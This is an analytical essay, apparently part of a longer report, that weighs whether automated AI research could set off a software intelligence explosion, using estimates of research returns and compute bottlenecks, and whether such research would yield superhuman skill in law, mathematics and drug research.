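AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which shows that AI has improved Google DeepMind's training process. But a single saving doesn't show that the company's progress is speeding up, which would require such savings to become more frequent or larger. METR's figure of 1.4 doesn't show this either, because it combines models from many developers.

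Revenue figures show how such combined numbers can mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total would have accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

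## Would automated AI research produce superhuman ability in other fields?

Automated AI research would probably soon produce superhuman ability in fields where a computer can check the work. It would take longer in fields where only real-world results can show whether the work is good, and nobody knows how much longer. The outcome depends on whether AI-driven research keeps getting faster and whether its results help in subjects such as medicine and law. Researchers have some data on the first question, though it is poor, and little except arguments on the second.

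### When does the feedback loop speed up?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find better ways to build AI, the resulting systems do the same thing faster, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Software matters most because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and manufacture.

Fully automated research would be fast even without an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands. An explosion would also require progress to keep accelerating after this first jump. Better software lets the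 same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up progress, but the researchers also use up the easy ideas, which slows it down.

Economists summarise this balance in a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software is twice as efficient if a model needs half as much computing power to reach the same level. In symbols,

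A ∝ E^r

where A is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far. To double A, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, the effort available each month doubles too. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

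| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years 2 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 2 years 2 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1 year 9 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless the company adds chips or people.

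At r = 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 29 months. That is impossible, so the formula can describe only the early part of an explosion. Progress could still speed up greatly during that part. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with typical estimates of r and no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. The formula gives the same tenfold rise for r = 1.5 if the first doubling takes four months. At that pace, what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

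### Where the estimates of r come from

The typical estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, come from an Epoch AI analysis, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). It compares the growth in software efficiency with the number of research papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large enough that r could be above or below 1.

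Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work that contributed a lot to residual connections, the shortcuts between network layers that many language models use.

Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Their figures imply that each year staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing power about 3.7-fold and training efficiency about threefold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. On that assumption, software efficiency doubled slightly less often than effort, so r is about 0.96.

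This answer depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With tenfold growth, the same calculation gives an r of about 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, which made an explosion look less likely. The measure of effort could also be wrong. AI companies borrow ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including universities would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r.

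The rate of improvement also varies with the task. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, cites efficiency doubling times of about 15 months for image recognition, eight months for training language models and 25 days for the video game Dota. Forethought settled on six months for language models and concluded that software probably improves quickly enough for a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency in one narrow task may be a poor guide to a system that does all of AI research.

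The formula would be open to doubt even with perfect data. Economists developed it for whole economies, in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but forecasters now apply it to research effort that could grow a thousandfold. It also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which implies that an infinite number of them would make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

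The formula also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI, although a million extra copies of a weak model may add very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. In its model, efficiency gains let the same chips supply more AI research, and capability gains reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Extra work on one task cannot fully make up for a shortage on another. For example, if no model can choose a good research question, people will still have to choose it, however many copies can run the experiments.

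A reader of the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the result look better supported than it was.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to test the loop using AI's actual effect on research. They calculated that progress would accelerate without growth in other inputs if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised research productivity by at least 15%. Based on the uplift that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The gap is substantial, because over ten points 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase and 15% to a fourfold one. But they found that the effect of each point has been growing, and they published in September,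 before METR reported on Anthropic.

Because of that report, Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but says the evidence "could still go either way".

### How far can labour replace computing power?

The calculation of r above assumes that the number of AI researchers is all that matters, but they also need chips for experiments. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, leaving about 90% for experiments. A simple formula that includes both inputs is

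pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × compute)

With a fixed amount of compute, making software progress 1.7 times as fast requires 1.7² = 2.9 times as much labour. AI has also sped up progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times, but this figure covers overall progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, so it requires a larger increase in labour. If software used to provide between half and two thirds of progress, labour must have grown roughly four- to sixfold.

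Under the same formula, an explosion is much harder to start. Doubling AI labour without adding chips raises research effort by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, so r has to exceed 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last. Ho and Whitfill think compute has about twice the weight of labour, which would raise the threshold to 3. All their estimates of r are below that, as is the r of 2 from the higher estimate of software progress.

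But even the square-root formula may be too optimistic about labour. It assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips, whereas in practice they may run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments. How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, the σ in Thomas Kwa's estimate of uplift. If labour and compute have equal weight and each starts at 1, the more general formula is

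pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is labour and C is compute. The square-root formula is the case where σ = 1. The table shows how much faster software progress becomes when C stays at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

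*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the limit at about 30 for the case in the second row, where ρ is −0.2. A company at that limit would make as much software progress in one year as it would in 30 years at today's pace. The limit would eventually stop the acceleration, but AI might have changed radically by then.

The first three rows are similar for ten times the labour but very different for unlimited labour, so today's companies provide little evidence about what millions of AI researchers could do. If Anthropic's software progress is now 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, as Ajeya Cotra estimated, and its experiment compute hasn't grown any faster, then σ can't be as low as 0.5. But that conclusion doesn't hold if the company also gave its researchers many more chips, as Karthik Tadepalli suspects.

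Davidson also thinks METR's report is evidence only against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure σ directly, gives two opposite estimates. The first implies that labour can easily replace compute. The second accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve frontier models. When the largest models need ten times as much compute, the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments at that scale. With this adjustment, σ falls to about zero, meaning that extra labour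 would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. But Epoch AI suggests that much of the past gain in efficiency came from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Researchers with a fixed number of chips could have trouble discovering such innovations, and would gain less from them.

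Forethought's partial answer is that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. A company could also improve models of a fixed size instead of building larger ones, which would keep the compute per experiment from growing, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way. Efficiency gains could also shorten training runs, which can take three months or more and would otherwise delay each round of AI self-improvement.

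In April 2026, Redwood Research compared widely differing estimates of how much labour would have to speed up to double overall AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt guessed about five times, and he thought the AI Futures Project's model implied about eight. Anthropic's estimate was about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff reported. If AI has doubled the company's pace since then, 40 looks too high, because staff now report an uplift of only about 12 and may be exaggerating.

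*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a still more pessimistic assumption, that software progress follows spending on compute. In its model, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If compute grows as OpenAI projected, the model predicts a seven-year delay in reaching one-month time horizons at 80% reliability. Because the model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, its forecast is not evidence against one. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so their growth alone can't show whether horizons would have grown without more compute.

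An explosion could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give two ways it could happen. First, some improvements have a limit. A program that already uses half a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Second, AI may improve only part of the process. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Spurts are most likely in work that is easy to check, such as speeding up existing code, while choosing a new network design could remain slow.

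### From AI research to other work

Even if AI's self-improvement kept accelerating, AI could remain mediocre at law. Cunningham and colleagues show this by dividing AI's abilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities affect whether self-improvement accelerates. Broad abilities also accelerate if better algorithms keep improving them, but these gains may shrink if the necessary data is missing. The economists admit that this division is too clean. They expect that a narrow acceleration could include mathematics and most programming, and that its benefits could eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

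The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about going from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In November, it forecast an SAR in 2027 and a substantial chance of TED-AI the same year. The group reasons that automated researchers would remove the weaknesses that keep AI from doing other jobs. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo found it especially plausible that AI is held back by needing too many examples and by not continuing to learn while it works. He wasn't sure that AI had to overcome either weakness to automate most AI research, and he expected new methods to follow soon after the research sped up.

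In that December forecast, the group was uncertain about the later steps. Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, which is well beyond TED-AI, would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder (AC), and a 60% chance within three years.

The group's model offers little independent support for the step to TED-AI. It simulates AI research in detail but no other profession, and then converts research ability into general ability, a conversion the AI Futures Project describes as "very rough". The December version also assumed that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thought modelling data properly would probably make the forecast a little later, especially if AI-generated training data proves unreliable. For law or medicine, the assumption about data matters more than the value of r, because a faster algorithm is of limited use without data to learn from.

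### Can AI learn a job without doing it?

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have practice material for programming but not for most other work. He therefore expects an AI that improved itself in isolation inside a data centre to achieve ever higher test scores without becoming much better at real jobs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

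The internet contains an enormous number of actual programs, but for most occupations it contains only descriptions, commentary and advice, such as biographies of successful politicians. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

One reply is that automated researchers could invent AI that learns from far fewer examples, but Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are none. Another is that AI could practise in simulations, but somebody must then decide what counts as success. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark.

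In markets, the necessary information may not exist yet. A company finds out whether customers want a new product by offering it to them, and no simulation can include preferences that nobody has revealed. Reed considers this objection more fundamental than his other one, but also more speculative.

This is a good argument against perfect knowledge, but an AI can be superhuman without it. Human managers don't know what customers will buy either, and each has learned from a single career. An AI only has to guess better than they do. It would still need some relevant experience, but perhaps not much.

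Reed also doubts that isolated researchers could design AI that learns well on the job, because they would lack varied real problems on which to compare learning methods. This part of his case is weaker, because researchers could test each method on unfamiliar games, invented programming languages and school subjects left out of training. People who learn quickly from artificial exercises often learn quickly at work too, although nobody has shown that this would be true of AI.

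AI companies' agents already work for customers, so the companies aren't isolated. Kokotajlo has suggested that learning from all these agents together could make up for AI needing more examples than people do. If 10,000 copies of a model work for one day and share what they learn, they gain about 27 years of experience. This is consistent with Reed's main claim that deployment must supply the data, but it suggests that deployment could supply it quickly. Customers would have to agree to share the data, and even 10,000 copies working at once can't learn how a project turns out until it ends.

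The definition of TED-AI gives the AI three months and a large company's resources to prepare, which makes Reed's objection less important for some jobs. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could spend that time practising bookkeeping or customer support with real clients. Three months would be much less useful for learning to run a company or judge a long-term investment.

Claude Opus 5's security skills suggest that models can learn skills they haven't practised. But security is close to programming, so this gives little reason to expect the same in management or diplomacy.

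### Mathematics and drug research

Both sides expect automated AI research to work well in mathematics. Software can check a proof in seconds or minutes, and AI can generate new problems for itself, so a better training method can improve a model's mathematical ability without outside data. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had built an SAR, which suggests that developers may not need one to reach superhuman skill in such fields. An SAR could still make that skill cheaper and extend it to areas of mathematics where formal proofs are rare. It would have more difficulty training a model to recognize which theorems are worth proving, because proof-checking software can't measure that.

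Drug research is a much better test of the disagreement. If a biology experiment takes six weeks and an automatic check of a program takes one minute, a programming model gets about 60,000 results for every one from the biology laboratory, with the same number running at once. Chan and colleagues similarly say that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI software and find which ones speed up their own progress, while feedback in biology may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

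An automated AI researcher could reduce this disadvantage by finding methods that learn more from each experiment. It could also use old experiments as practice. A model would read the design of a study it had never seen, predict the result and compare its prediction with what happened. This would give it quick feedback even in fields where experiments are slow. In some situations, AI can already predict better than human experts which ideas in AI research will succeed. But journals publish more successes than failures, and past experiments cover only what people thought to test. A model trained this way might become better than any biologist at judging familiar kinds of experiment but remain unreliable about new ones.

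The AI Futures Project's path is plausible for some skills in biology and doubtful for others. Fairly soon after an SAR arrives, AI could become superhuman at reading the literature, analysing data and choosing the next experiment. But predicting how an entirely new kind of drug will affect patients would probably require trials of similar drugs, and better AI can't shorten a two-year trial to a week.

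Superhuman AI biologists wouldn't necessarily make medicine advance much faster either, because even an AI that met the definition of TED-AI could still have to wait for trial results. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and trials and manufacturing take seven of those, making everything else instant would make development only 1.4 times as fast.

Companies that already have the relevant data could therefore become very important. Drug makers hold records of failed compounds and trials that never appeared in journals, and an AI company could buy access to them much faster than it could repeat the experiments. Reed expects the owners of such records to have far more power than they realise. He also thinks AI companies may enter one industry after another, because running a business would give them data that their customers won't share.
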